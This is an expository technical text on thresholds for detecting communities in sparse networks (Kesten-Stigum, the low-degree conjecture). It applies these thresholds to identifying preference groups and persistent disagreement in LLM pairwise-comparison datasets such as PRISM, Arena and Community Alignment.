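With d = 3, ten generations produce 59,049 rabbits and a random surplus of about 243. If λ = 2/3, about 1,024 rabbits have unbroken lines, enough to decide the vote. If λ = 1/3, only about one does. Each generation multiplies the ratio of unbroken lines to random surplus by λ√d, which is 1.15 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. Over many generations, the ratio becomes large if λ√d is even slightly above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is even slightly below, so the boundary is λ√d = 1, or dλ² = 1.

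The same reasoning applies to networks because sparse ones contain few short loops. A person's contacts, their contacts' contacts and so on therefore form something close to a family tree. Each link acts like a birth, copying the group label with probability λ and otherwise picking a label at random. (Real social networks are full of loops, since people introduce their friends to each other.)

This calculation treats the rabbits with random colours as independent, but they aren't, because a whole branch can descend from one ancestor with the wrong colour. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (Ghandali, 2026) accounts for this. Below the threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio still falls to zero with distance. Above it, the squared ratio settles at dλ² − 1, which is only 1/3 for the network with a = 5 and b = 1. With two groups, crossing the threshold therefore makes detection possible,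 but accuracy starts barely above chance and rises as dλ² increases.

The tree also helps to show that detection is impossible below the threshold. Suppose we knew the true group of everyone ℓ steps away from a person. If even that information becomes useless for guessing the person's group as ℓ grows, the links alone can't reveal it either. For two groups, the information does become useless whenever dλ² is below 1, no matter how a method combines the known groups.

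### From prediction to proof

Physicists found the threshold for detecting groups in networks before mathematicians proved it. In *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011), Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues used a technique developed for disordered materials to predict a sharp change from undetectable to detectable groups. Their longer paper, *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011), also describes a transition between easy problems and those that are solvable but hard.

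Abbe (2017) reviews the proofs that followed in *Community detection and stochastic block models*. For two groups, Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved in 2012 that detection is impossible below the threshold. In 2014 Massoulié, and separately Mossel, Neeman and Sly, proved that efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, succeed above it. Abbe and Sandon later proved that efficient detection is possible above the threshold for any fixed number of groups.

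For two equal groups, fast methods can find the groups above the threshold. Below it, no method can find them or even reliably tell the network from a random one with no groups.

### Possible in principle, but perhaps not in practice

Below the threshold, the links can still contain enough information to beat chance if there are five or more groups, but the known methods of extracting it take far too long. In *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks*, Banks, Moore and colleagues (2016) analysed a method that tries every possible grouping until it finds one with the expected numbers of links within and between groups. They proved that this can succeed below the threshold with five or more groups if links are more likely between groups, and with 11 or more if links are more likely within them. But even 100 people can be divided among five labelled groups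 in about 8 × 10⁶⁹ ways. Banks and colleagues also proved that no method works if dλ² is below 2 ln(q − 1)/(q − 1), which is 0.69 for five groups.

Three and four groups are borderline cases. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022) proves that no method can detect the groups below the threshold if the mean degree is large enough. It leaves open whether this also holds for three groups when the mean degree is low. With four groups, exhaustive search can succeed below the threshold if the mean degree is low and links are more likely between groups than within them. Physicists predict that this is no longer possible above a mean degree of about 22.

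Moore gives an example with five groups in which links occur only between different groups. The links contain enough information to find the groups once the mean degree exceeds about 13.2, but efficient methods succeed only above 16. Between these values, a fast method tends to get stuck. Belief propagation, for instance, estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group and repeatedly updates it from their contacts' probabilities. With random starting values, it ends up rating all five groups equally likely for everyone. It stays close to the truth if it starts there, but finding such a starting point by luck is exponentially unlikely.

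Ghandali reproduced this in a simulated network with 50,000 nodes, five groups and dλ² = 0.95. Belief propagation labelled 91% of the nodes correctly when it started from the true groups and 24% when it started at random, compared with 20% by chance. A method could therefore score very well on a benchmark that lets it start near the right answer, even if it cannot solve the problem without that advantage.

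*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) reports that no efficient algorithm is known to succeed in this gap, but nobody has proved that efficient detection is impossible there. The main theoretical evidence that it is impossible comes from low-degree polynomials, which are formulas that multiply small sets of link indicators (1 for a link, 0 for none) and add up the results. Counting triangles is an example, since a triangle exists when the product of three indicators is 1. Many fast methods are equivalent or close to such formulas, and researchers have proved that the formulas fail below the threshold when the number of groups is fixed.

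Extending results about these formulas to all efficient algorithms relies on the low-degree conjecture. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that the name is used loosely for the idea that, on suitable problems, no efficient algorithm can succeed where these formulas fail. *Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) shows that an extended version of the conjecture would rule out efficient detection below the threshold.

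However, the conjecture is false in its general form. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that covers somewhat slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard one. Mao constructed random networks in which any small set of links looks exactly like a series of coin flips, yet a fast algebraic test can distinguish the networks from purely random ones. The construction has a special algebraic structure and is not a block model, so it doesn't provide a fast way to detect groups below the threshold. But it does show that the failure of low-degree polynomials is only evidence that a problem is hard, not proof.

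### When the number of groups grows

All of these results assume that the number of groups stays fixed as the network grows. In *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which the number of groups grows too. They found that the results change at about √n groups, or 1,000 groups in a network of a million people. With fewer groups, an efficient algorithm works above the threshold and low-degree polynomials fail below it, as before. With many more, an efficient algorithm can succeed even below the threshold.

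The algorithm counts walks along links from one person to another, leaving out walks that immediately double back. Ghandali gives a short calculation of why the number of groups matters. For walks of k steps, the signal-to-noise ratio for a single pair of people is

(dλ²)^(k/2) × q/√n

With a few large groups, q/√n is tiny, so each pair provides little information and a method has to pool evidence from whole neighbourhoods. With far more than √n groups, q/√n is large enough to make up for dλ² being below 1, and the method can test pairs directly.

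For this case, where q = n^χ with χ above 1/2, Chin and colleagues propose that efficient detection requires dλ^(1/χ) to exceed roughly 1. They proved that their algorithm works above this threshold, up to a logarithmic factor, but left open whether any efficient algorithm works below it. Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) support the proposal in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*. They proved that low-degree polynomials fail below the threshold at any density of links, again up to logarithmic factors, and found efficient algorithms that match it in many denser networks by counting small patterns of links.

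In this setting, it is much easier to detect that groups exist than to find out who belongs to them. Chin and colleagues proved that when the number of groups grows, counting triangles is enough to tell the network from a random one, even where no method can recover the groups.

### What the threshold means for benchmarks

The threshold lets a designer choose how hard a test will be. Ghandali compared methods on simulated networks with 50,000 nodes and five groups, in which links were more likely between groups than within them. The table gives the percentage of nodes each method labelled correctly; random guessing would get 20%. The spectral method sorts nodes using eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links. Gibbs sampling reassigns one node at a time, favouring groups that fit the node's links, and here it made 2,000 passes through the network. Gibbs sampling and belief propagation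 both started from random labels or probabilities.

| dλ² | Spectral method | Belief propagation | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| 0.95 | 24.3 | 23.8 | 20.9 |
| 1.00 | 26.4 | 92.7 | 21.1 |
| 1.50 | 68.9 | 99.0 | 21.6 |
| 2.00 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 22.1 |
| 3.00 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The three methods would look about equally good on a benchmark with dλ² = 3 and equally useless on one with dλ² = 0.6, but at 1.5 their scores range from 22% to 99%. Only tests between the extremes show which method to use. Many of the planted preference tests in the last section were at the easy end, because their two groups of users always followed opposite rules.

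Whether a failure is the method's fault also depends on which side of the threshold the network is on. In Ghandali's two-group networks, a common spectral method that uses the plain table of who links to whom stayed at 50% at dλ² = 2, above the threshold, where belief propagation reached 90%. The spectral method failed because a few people with unusually many links skewed its results. At dλ² = 0.5, below the threshold, belief propagation was at chance too, and no other method would have done better.

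Thresholds of this kind are exact only for infinitely large networks. In finite networks, accuracy changes gradually around the threshold. With two groups and dλ² = 0.9, a better spectral method labelled 53.3% of nodes correctly in networks of 12,500 nodes, 52.2% at 50,000 and 51.4% at 200,000. At dλ² = 1.1, it scored between 61% and 62% at all three sizes. Running a benchmark at several sizes can therefore show whether a score slightly above chance reflects detectable groups or will fall to chance as the network grows.

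A method's own estimate of how distinct the groups are cannot replace these checks. Ghandali had an algorithm estimate a and b from the links. In six runs where the true value of dλ² was between 0.4 and 0.9, the algorithm started from an assumed value of 2.5 and ended between 1.06 and 1.09 every time. It therefore reported groups just strong enough to detect when they were undetectable. The designer of a planted benchmark knows a and b, and so can calculate the true value directly.

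Researchers can only estimate how far a real network is from the threshold. Abbe does this for a popular test case, a network of links among 1,222 blogs about the 2004 US elections. The best algorithms agree with the blogs' recorded political leanings about 95% of the time, although researchers dispute whether recorded labels like these are a network's true communities. If the block model fits the data, the equivalent of dλ² is about 7.8, which is so far above the threshold that a high score on the blogs is little evidence of how well a method would detect weaker groups.

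## How much data does it take to find groups of people by their preferences?

The network threshold compares the strength of the groups with the random variation in people's links. Preference data contain no links, but whether two people agree on a comparison is weak evidence of whether they belong to the same group. This is enough to work out a similar threshold for preferences.

A method may see only who picked what, or it may also use the text of the responses. The calculations below for both cases are idealised derivations adapted from results about related problems, not theorems about real preference data. They assume two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes.

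### Labels alone

Suppose that each user answers m comparisons and that k users judge each comparison. One group leans towards response A and the other towards B, but the method has no information about which group favours which. Users follow their group's direction with probability (1 + δ)/2, which we call their adherence. Their answers are coin flips when δ is 0 and always follow their group's direction when δ is 1.

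1. Two members of the same group agree on a comparison if both follow the group or both depart from it, which happens with probability (1 + δ²)/2. Members of opposite groups agree with probability (1 − δ²)/2. So δ² plays the part that λ played in the network.
2. A person reached through one comparison has answered m − 1 others, and k − 1 other people judged each of those. Each person therefore leads to (m − 1)(k − 1) new people, which corresponds to d.
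3. The network condition dλ² > 1 becomes

(m − 1)(k − 1)δ⁴ > 1

With m = 20 comparisons per person and k = 10 judges per comparison, each person leads to 19 × 9 = 171 others, and δ must exceed about 0.28, which corresponds to 64% adherence. At that level, members of the same group agree on 54% of the comparisons they share, and members of opposite groups agree on 46%. The required adherence rises to 74% with two judges per comparison and falls to 58% with 100. Because δ is raised to the fourth power, finding groups with half the δ takes 16 times as many of these connections.

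Often only some comparisons divide the groups. If five of each user's 20 do, and it is known which ones, (m − 1)(k − 1) falls to 4 × 9 = 36 and δ must exceed about 0.41 (70% adherence). If the divisive comparisons aren't known and people answer the rest at random, the average signal from a shared comparison drops from δ² to δ²/4, and δ must exceed about 0.55 (78%).

If only one person judges each comparison, k − 1 is zero and labels alone cannot identify the groups, however many users there are. The method has no information about which response each group favours, so a pick of A is equally likely to come from either group.

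### Three published results that resemble this one

The closest match is research on paying online workers for small tasks, such as deciding whether an image is suitable for children. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) consider tasks with unknown correct answers and workers of unknown reliability. If we replace the correct answer with the response that one group favours, members of the other group become workers who are usually wrong. Karger and colleagues prove that their algorithm works when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1, where ℓ workers do each task, each worker does r tasks, and q is the average of (2 × accuracy − 1)². Members of both groups have (2 × accuracy − 1)² = δ², so q = δ² and the condition is the same as the one above.

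Their theorem requires workers to be right on average, so it doesn't strictly cover two equal groups. Without that assumption, nobody could tell the correct answers from their opposites, but that is harmless here because the names of the groups are arbitrary. In simulations below the threshold, running the algorithm longer made its answers worse, and it could not beat a simple majority vote.

*Spectral Detection in the Censored Block Model* (Saade, Lelarge and colleagues, 2015) studies a network in which each link carries a sign saying whether two people belong to the same group, and the sign is wrong with probability ε. Detection is possible only if the average number of links per person exceeds 1/(1 − 2ε)². We can treat two judges of the same comparison as linked, with agreement as the sign, so that 1 − 2ε = δ². Using (m − 1)(k − 1) as the average number of links gives the preference threshold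 again. The match is imperfect because all the judges of one comparison are linked to each other, whereas links in the censored model are independent. Saade and colleagues proved that two fast algorithms work down to the limit. These algorithms return an error instead of groups when they find no signal, which is what a null control tests for.

In the bipartite block model, links run only between two separate sets, such as users and comparisons. *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model* (Florescu and Perkins, 2015) proves that no method can detect groups in the smaller set if, in the notation used here, mkδ⁴ is 1 or less. This condition uses m and k instead of m − 1 and k − 1 because the number of links per node varies at random. For averages of 20 and 10 links per node, the boundary is δ = 0.27, almost the same as before. Florescu and Perkins also found that the singular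 value decomposition, a standard way of finding patterns in a table, can fail well above the threshold when one set is much larger than the other. A simple modification fixes this, so a personalisation method could miss groups that a better analysis of the same labels would find.

### Adding the text of the responses

A method that can use the text doesn't need several people to judge the same comparison. Someone who likes short answers will show that preference across many different prompts, and the method can match them with others who share it.

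Suppose each response's embedding contains p numbers, which we call features. For each comparison, we subtract the rejected response's features from the picked one's. In the idealised model, these differences vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, but the groups lean opposite ways along one hidden direction. The signal c is how far a user's picks lean their group's way on average, measured in standard deviations.

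Averaging a user's m differences leaves the lean of c intact but shrinks the random variance to 1/m. Relative to that noise, the groups add extra variance of mc² along the hidden direction. We then have to find this direction among the p possible ones, using N users. Some directions will look unusually variable by chance, especially if there are many features and few users. The extra variance stands out only if

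mc² > √(p/N)

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, described in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). The direction of greatest variance in the data is correlated with the hidden direction only above the threshold. *Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for two equal groups that converts to the same condition. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for two equal groups, no statistical test can reliably detect the groups below the threshold, even with unlimited computing time.

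With 1,500 users, 20 answers each and 4,096 features (a common number for mid-sized language models), √(p/N) is 1.65, and c must exceed about 0.29. To convert this threshold into adherence, we can assume that users pick the response further along their group's direction with probability (1 + δ)/2, however large the gap between the two responses. The average gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, so c ≈ 0.8δ. The threshold is then δ = 0.36, or roughly 68% adherence.

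The formula needs a correction when users give very few answers. If each user gives only one, the two groups' opposite leanings cancel out and every pick looks like a coin flip, so the corrected extra variance is (m − 1)c². With 20 answers per user, the correction raises the required adherence by only about half a point.

Doubling the answers per user helps about as much as quadrupling the number of users, because the condition depends on m directly but on N only through its square root. Reducing the number of features also helps. If we knew that the division lay among ten features instead of 4,096, the required adherence would fall from 68% to 54%. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), in the limit as p/N approaches zero, the transition disappears and any fixed amount of extra variance becomes detectable.

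*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) similarly reduces the number of dimensions, but without using text. For users who compare items from a shared list, its algorithm calculates each item's wins minus losses for each user, then clusters users by these scores instead of by their answers to every possible pair. The scores are much less noisy, which made the clustering more accurate in the paper's experiments.

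### Finding the division is easier than placing a person

A method can combine everyone's answers to learn what divides the groups, but it has only a person's own answers to decide which group they belong to. With 1.5 million users instead of 1,500, still with 20 answers each, the groups would become detectable at about 53% adherence. But even if we knew the dividing direction perfectly, a majority vote over each person's 20 answers would put 39% of people in the wrong group at that adherence. Getting that down to 5% would take about 650 answers per person.

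Karger and colleagues derived that, for their tasks, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of answers proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε). With the roles of workers and tasks swapped, placing one person takes a number proportional to (1/δ²) × log(1/ε), so halving δ quadruples the number of answers needed. At the labels-only threshold of 64% adherence, someone who knew which response each group favoured would still misplace about 10% of people after 20 answers from each.

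A method can need less data if it chooses its questions well. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses shared reward functions with individual weights, as LoRe does, and asks new users about the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty over their weights. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

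Learning everyone's preferences also takes more data when people differ in several ways. According to *Preference Completion* (2015), if r underlying dimensions explain everyone's tastes, each user must make about r × (1 + items/users) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With equal numbers of items and users, that is about 2r comparisons each. This result assumes that users compare items from the same list.

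### Real datasets on the same scale

Users in PRISM rarely judge the same thing. Its 1,500 participants made a median of 19 comparisons each, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists one annotator per prompt. With k = 1, PRISM's labels alone cannot reveal groups. The rule in *Preference Completion* leads to the same conclusion. If every comparison includes two new responses, a user who answers m comparisons accounts for 2m items, so the rule requires at least 1 + 2m answers from someone who gave only m.

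Shenfeld and colleagues ran into this problem. Their method needs overlap between users, so they had a language model imitate PRISM's participants and generate 50 judgements per prompt. They call the learning problem "ill-posed" without such overlap. This is true when only the labels are used, but the text-based calculation suggests that it does not hold in general. With 1,500 users giving 19 answers each, groups could be detectable without any overlap at about 69% adherence or higher, if the groups divide along a direction in the features.

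Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, has far more users than PRISM but very few votes from each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in Arena's January 2024 data, or fewer than three each. If everyone had cast the average number of votes, the text-based threshold would be about 72% adherence. Arena has almost nine times as many votes as PRISM, but it would need slightly stronger groups because each user cast so few. Even if we knew the dividing direction exactly, sorting users by three votes each at 72% adherence would put 19% of them in the wrong group.

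Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, has much more data per person. Its 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each, and for 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Those shared prompts account for at least 25,820 answers, or about seven per annotator if spread evenly. With m = 7 and k = 10, the labels-only threshold is 68%, and the text-based threshold, using all 67 answers, is 58%. Both figures are rough, partly because annotators chose among four responses instead of two.

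Some datasets don't record who made each choice. One is HH, an older dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, which has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. These calculations therefore treat every answer as coming from a new user, so m = 1. With m = 1, neither approach can find two equal, opposed groups.

The table gives the adherence at which two equal, opposed groups would become detectable in datasets of these sizes. The last column assumes 4,096 features and uses m − 1.

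| Dataset | Users | Answers per user | Judges per comparison | Labels only | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 | 1 | Never | 69% |
| Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 2.7 | About 1 | Never | 72% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67, about 7 of them shared | At least 10 on shared prompts | 68% | 58% |
| PRISM with simulated judges | 1,500 | About 100 | 50 | 56% | 58% |

In most of the planted benchmarks described earlier, adherence was 100%. With m = 20 and k = 10, a noiseless benchmark has (m − 1)(k − 1)δ⁴ = 171, and detection requires only 1. The equivalent value for the network of political blogs was only about 7.8. For the PRISM data with simulated judges, it would be about 4,850 if the judges were perfectly consistent, but language models playing users are probably a little noisier.

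The text-based calculation gives a similar result. If each user gives 20 noiseless answers and there are 4,096 features, fewer than 30 users would be enough to cross the threshold. The formula isn't reliable for so few people, but it shows how little data a noiseless benchmark requires. The test becomes hard only when adherence falls a long way. With m = 20 and k = 10, the value is still 10.7 at 75% adherence, then drops to 1.4 at 65% and 0.3 at 60%.

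### Where the analogy breaks down

Real groups are rarely equal in size. If the minority makes up a tenth of users, a method that puts everyone in the majority is already 90% accurate, so "better than chance" needs another definition. Networks have the same problem. Abbe points out that the original conjecture about the network threshold required methods to beat this trivial answer, and that this version is false for some uneven networks.

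Unequal groups can be easier to find, because the average of all users' preferences leans towards the majority's taste and so reveals the direction that divides the groups. But this doesn't work if both groups also share strong preferences, for instance for accurate answers, because the average then mixes the shared taste with the majority's. Only the differences between users then reveal the division. If the minority is a share π of users, the variance from those differences is 4π(1 − π) times what it would be with equal groups, or 0.36 times for a minority of one tenth. In the example with 1,500 users and 20 answers each, a minority of that size raises the required adherence from 68% to about 80%.

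Shared preferences can also produce misleading groups. If everyone prefers accurate answers but some people read more carefully than others, users may differ most in how attentive they are, and a method could report careful and careless users as two groups with different tastes. But shared preferences also make it easier to learn useful features. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that reward estimates for a minority can be extremely inaccurate when they are based only on the minority's few comparisons. Its method therefore learns common features from everyone's data and uses the minority's answers only for what is specific to them.

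Both calculations also assume that the method starts with no information about what people disagree on. A pretrained language model already represents length, formality and political slant, so developers can begin with a short list of likely divisions, as in the example with ten features. Shenfeld and colleagues did something similar when they learned their reward functions from simulated users and then fitted weights for 28 volunteers, using 15 answers from each. Those answers were needed only to place each volunteer on differences the method had already learned. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. But if the real division isn't on the list, collecting more answers won't reveal it.

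Finally, developers may have information about users beyond their comparisons, such as their survey answers or whom they talk to. Deshpande and colleagues calculated how much this can help when a network and a set of features both reflect the same two groups. The network contributes dλ², the features contribute (mc²)² × N/p in the notation used here, and detection becomes possible when the sum exceeds 1. If each source contributes 0.6, the groups can be detected only by combining them. Deshpande and colleagues proved this threshold for networks with many links per person, and *Contextual Stochastic Block Model* (Lu, 2020) proved it for sparse ones. *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models* (2026) extends the theory to several networks at once. The extra information has to reflect the same division as the preferences. Knowing how people vote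 won't help find those who like short answers unless the two are correlated.

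## Can comparisons show whether people disagree or are merely inconsistent?

Detection thresholds describe how much data a method needs, but some questions stay open however much data a developer collects, because different populations would produce the same data. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. The last section gave an example where identifiability fails. When each user gives only one answer, two equal and opposed groups produce the same data as a crowd choosing at random.

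### Three populations behind one vote

Suppose 1,000 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 500 pick each. At least three populations fit this result:

- Half of the people always prefer the short answer, and half always prefer the long one.
- Everyone's choice varies from moment to moment, and each person would pick the short answer half the time.
- Nobody sees a difference, but the website offers only two buttons, so people press one at random.

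The developer should personalise for the first population, treat the disagreement in the second as noise, and ask the third a better question. But if nobody knows which votes came from the same person, a million more won't distinguish the three cases, because the votes would still split 50–50 in each.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous votes on a comparison can reveal. They score a response of A as +1, B as −1 and "no difference" as 0, and describe the population by three numbers:

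- μ, the average direction, is the mean score over everyone.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between people's own average scores. Someone who picks A 90% of the time and B otherwise has an average score of 0.8.
- α, the non-binary share, is the share of responses that would be "no difference", a refusal or "I can't compare these" if the interface allowed it.

The share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous votes identify μ. They only put limits on the other two numbers. Every combination that satisfies

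α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fits the votes equally well. If A gets 70% of the votes, for example, μ is 0.4. Everyone may pick A 70% of the time (τ = 0, α = 0). Or 70% of people may always want A and 30% always want B (τ = 0.84, α = 0). Or 40% may always want A while the other 60% don't care and split evenly (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6). Only a unanimous vote removes the ambiguity.

Saravanan and colleagues also prove that no test based on anonymous votes can reliably tell two such populations apart. Any such test will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two populations.

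### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a comparison with the same person identifies τ, through the formula

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ²

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the person's two answers, each +1 or −1, and E is the average over people. This is the covariance of the two answers.

If people are split into two equal camps and each person picks their own camp's favourite 80% of the time, a person asked twice gives the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and different answers 32% of the time. The product Y₁Y₂ is +1 when the answers match and −1 when they don't, so it averages 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Since μ is 0, τ is also 0.36. If everyone answered by coin flip instead, the answers would match half the time and τ would be 0.

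Subtracting μ² matters when the vote is lopsided. If everyone picks A 70% of the time, a person's two answers match 58% of the time and their product averages 0.16. Since μ² is also 0.16, τ is 0. Without the subtraction, the 0.16 might look like persistent disagreement.

In the example with two camps, answers from two different people differ 50% of the time, and two answers from the same person differ 32% of the time. The gap is 18 percentage points, and it equals τ/2 in any population. For two equal, opposed groups, τ is also the δ² from the last section, so repeated answers from the same person give a direct estimate of the quantity on which the labels-only detection threshold depends.

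Repeating comparisons doesn't identify α, because people with no preference and people whose preferences fluctuate both change their answers half the time. A "no difference" button identifies α, but it doesn't separate people whose preferences fluctuate from camps with firm preferences. Using both repeated comparisons and the button identifies all three numbers.

| Population | Votes for A | Change their pick when asked again | Press "no difference" if they can | τ | α |
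|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Two camps, 80% consistent | 50% | 32% | 0% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Coin-flippers | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| People with no preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons that called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking further questions. The votes followed the same pattern in each case, and a rule that used only votes chose the right action about as often as chance. With repeats alone, the rule missed the comparisons that called for further questions, and with abstentions alone, it confused noise with persistent disagreement. It reliably chose the right action in all three cases only when it had both repeats and abstentions. The researchers generated the data from the constructions in their own proofs, so the simulation checks the mathematics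 but does not show how common each case is among real users.

### What these results assume

The formula for τ requires a person's two answers to be independent, given that person's tastes. Memory would violate this requirement. If coin-flippers remembered and repeated their first answer 40% of the time, their estimated τ would be 0.4, higher than the estimate for the two real camps with 80% consistency.

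The result for μ assumes that people with no preference split evenly when forced to choose. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and press the first button 75% of the time, while the others are evenly divided. The first response then gets 60% of the votes, although the average preference is zero. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the direction and size of this bias are unknown, anonymous votes don't identify even μ. A "no difference" button also fixes this, provided people without a preference use it.

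τ measures stable differences between people, whatever their source, so it may reflect different readings of the instructions as easily as different values. It can be above zero even when everyone tends to favour the same response. If half of people pick the more accurate answer 95% of the time and the other half, who read carelessly, pick it 60% of the time, τ is about 0.12. Similarly, α combines ties, refusals and comparisons that people find impossible, and telling them apart requires a separate button for each.

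Even a real preference can mislead if people find both responses acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes how training on pooled preferences turns several acceptable responses into one dominant target. The reward model then learns which response people find most acceptable, and developers may mistake that result for alignment with plural views.

### What two answers leave open

Two answers per person show how much people differ, but not how the differences are distributed. The two camps with 80% consistency have τ = 0.36, and so does a population in which 18% always pick A, 18% always pick B and the remaining 64% flip coins. Asking everyone two or three times gives identical results for the two populations. The results first differ with four answers per person, when all four match for 41% of people in the first population and 44% in the second.

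Asking each person the same comparison d times reveals only the first d moments of the distribution of p, a person's probability of picking A. These moments are the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Aiyer and Shao use this to work out how many repeats are needed to rank chatbots by average utility, or how much users value each one on average.

Votes alone can give the wrong ranking. Suppose chatbot A's reward is higher by 1 for 70% of users, and chatbot B's is higher by 4 for the other 30%. B's average reward is then higher by 0.5. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, A gets 73% of the first group's votes and 2% of the second's, so A wins with 52% overall. A strong preference adds little more to the vote than a moderate one, and if each person votes only once, adding more voters will not correct this.

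A finite number of repeats cannot determine average utility exactly, because average utility depends on log(p/(1 − p)), which no finite set of moments can reproduce. But the possible error shrinks exponentially with each repeat. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots, and that no method can do better. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. The more obvious method of estimating each user's utilities separately and averaging them can need four times as many repeats when Δ is halved. One of their algorithms randomly varies how many repeats it uses, and in one set of simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 on average.

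### Why a third response helps

Besides collecting repeats, developers can learn about hidden preference types by letting people choose among three responses instead of two, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows.

In their model, a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and formality, and each user answers once. If half the users have weights β and the other half have the exact opposite, −β, the share who pick A is

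½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

where d is the reward difference for the first half. The vote is 50–50 on every possible pair of responses, whether the groups disagree slightly or completely.

Suppose length is the only feature and people choose among a short, a medium and a long response. For half of them the rewards r are −2, 0 and 2, and for the other half they are 2, 0 and −2. Each person picks a response with probability proportional to e^r, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to three options. Then 44% pick the short response, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one, whereas people choosing at random would pick each a third of the time. The medium response is picked least because it is neither group's favourite, although it would win half the votes against either of the others alone.

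Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general result that, with three or more options and unlimited users, one pick per user identifies the whole distribution of weights. The features must vary enough, the responses people see must be unrelated to their tastes, and extreme weights must not be too common. The reward formula must also be correct. For example, the 44–12–44 split would equally fit a population of identical users who all dislike medium length, but a weighted sum of features rules out that preference by assumption. Adding some two-way comparisons would reveal these users, because they would pick medium over long only 21% of the time.

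In the paper's abstract, the negative result covers any finite amount of data per user, but the proof covers only one answer per user. In the example with 80% consistency, two answers linked to each user would reveal the opposed groups, because a user's picks on two different prompts would favour the same length 68% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flippers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied two-way answers identify an individual's exact weights, but this takes at least as many answers as there are features, which they consider unrealistic for a rich reward model.

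EM-DPO starts with several copies of a language model, one per type. It estimates the probability that each user belongs to each type, based on how well the copies predict that user's answers. It then retrains every copy with the answers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. If two types are equally common and their copies assign probabilities of 80% and 20% to a user's pick, the pick counts 80% towards the first type and 20% towards the second.

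One test of EM-DPO used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one noisy answer per simulated user. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known reached 71% to 77%. The third option therefore helped where the theory predicted, but most of the gap to those models remained. Some of the gain may have come from having more data, since a pick from three options rejects two responses instead of one.

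### Longer rankings

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies full rankings using the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, a person picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, choosing each response with probability proportional to e^r. Each ranking comes from one of k hidden groups, and the method has no information about which rankings come from the same person.

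Suppose half of people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. Rankings of any three of these responses would look exactly the same if the two groups instead ranked the four A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of three show that people split evenly over A against B and over C against D, but they don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. The developer can learn that only from rankings of all four responses or from separate answers that can be linked to the same person.

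Li, Wang and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to state that some mixtures of k groups are indistinguishable when the rankings contain 2k − 1 responses or fewer. Rankings therefore need at least four responses for two groups and 24 for 12 groups. The three-option result can require fewer responses because it assumes a reward built from known features, so choices about one set of responses carry information about others. The ranking theorem, by contrast, lets each group give each response any score.

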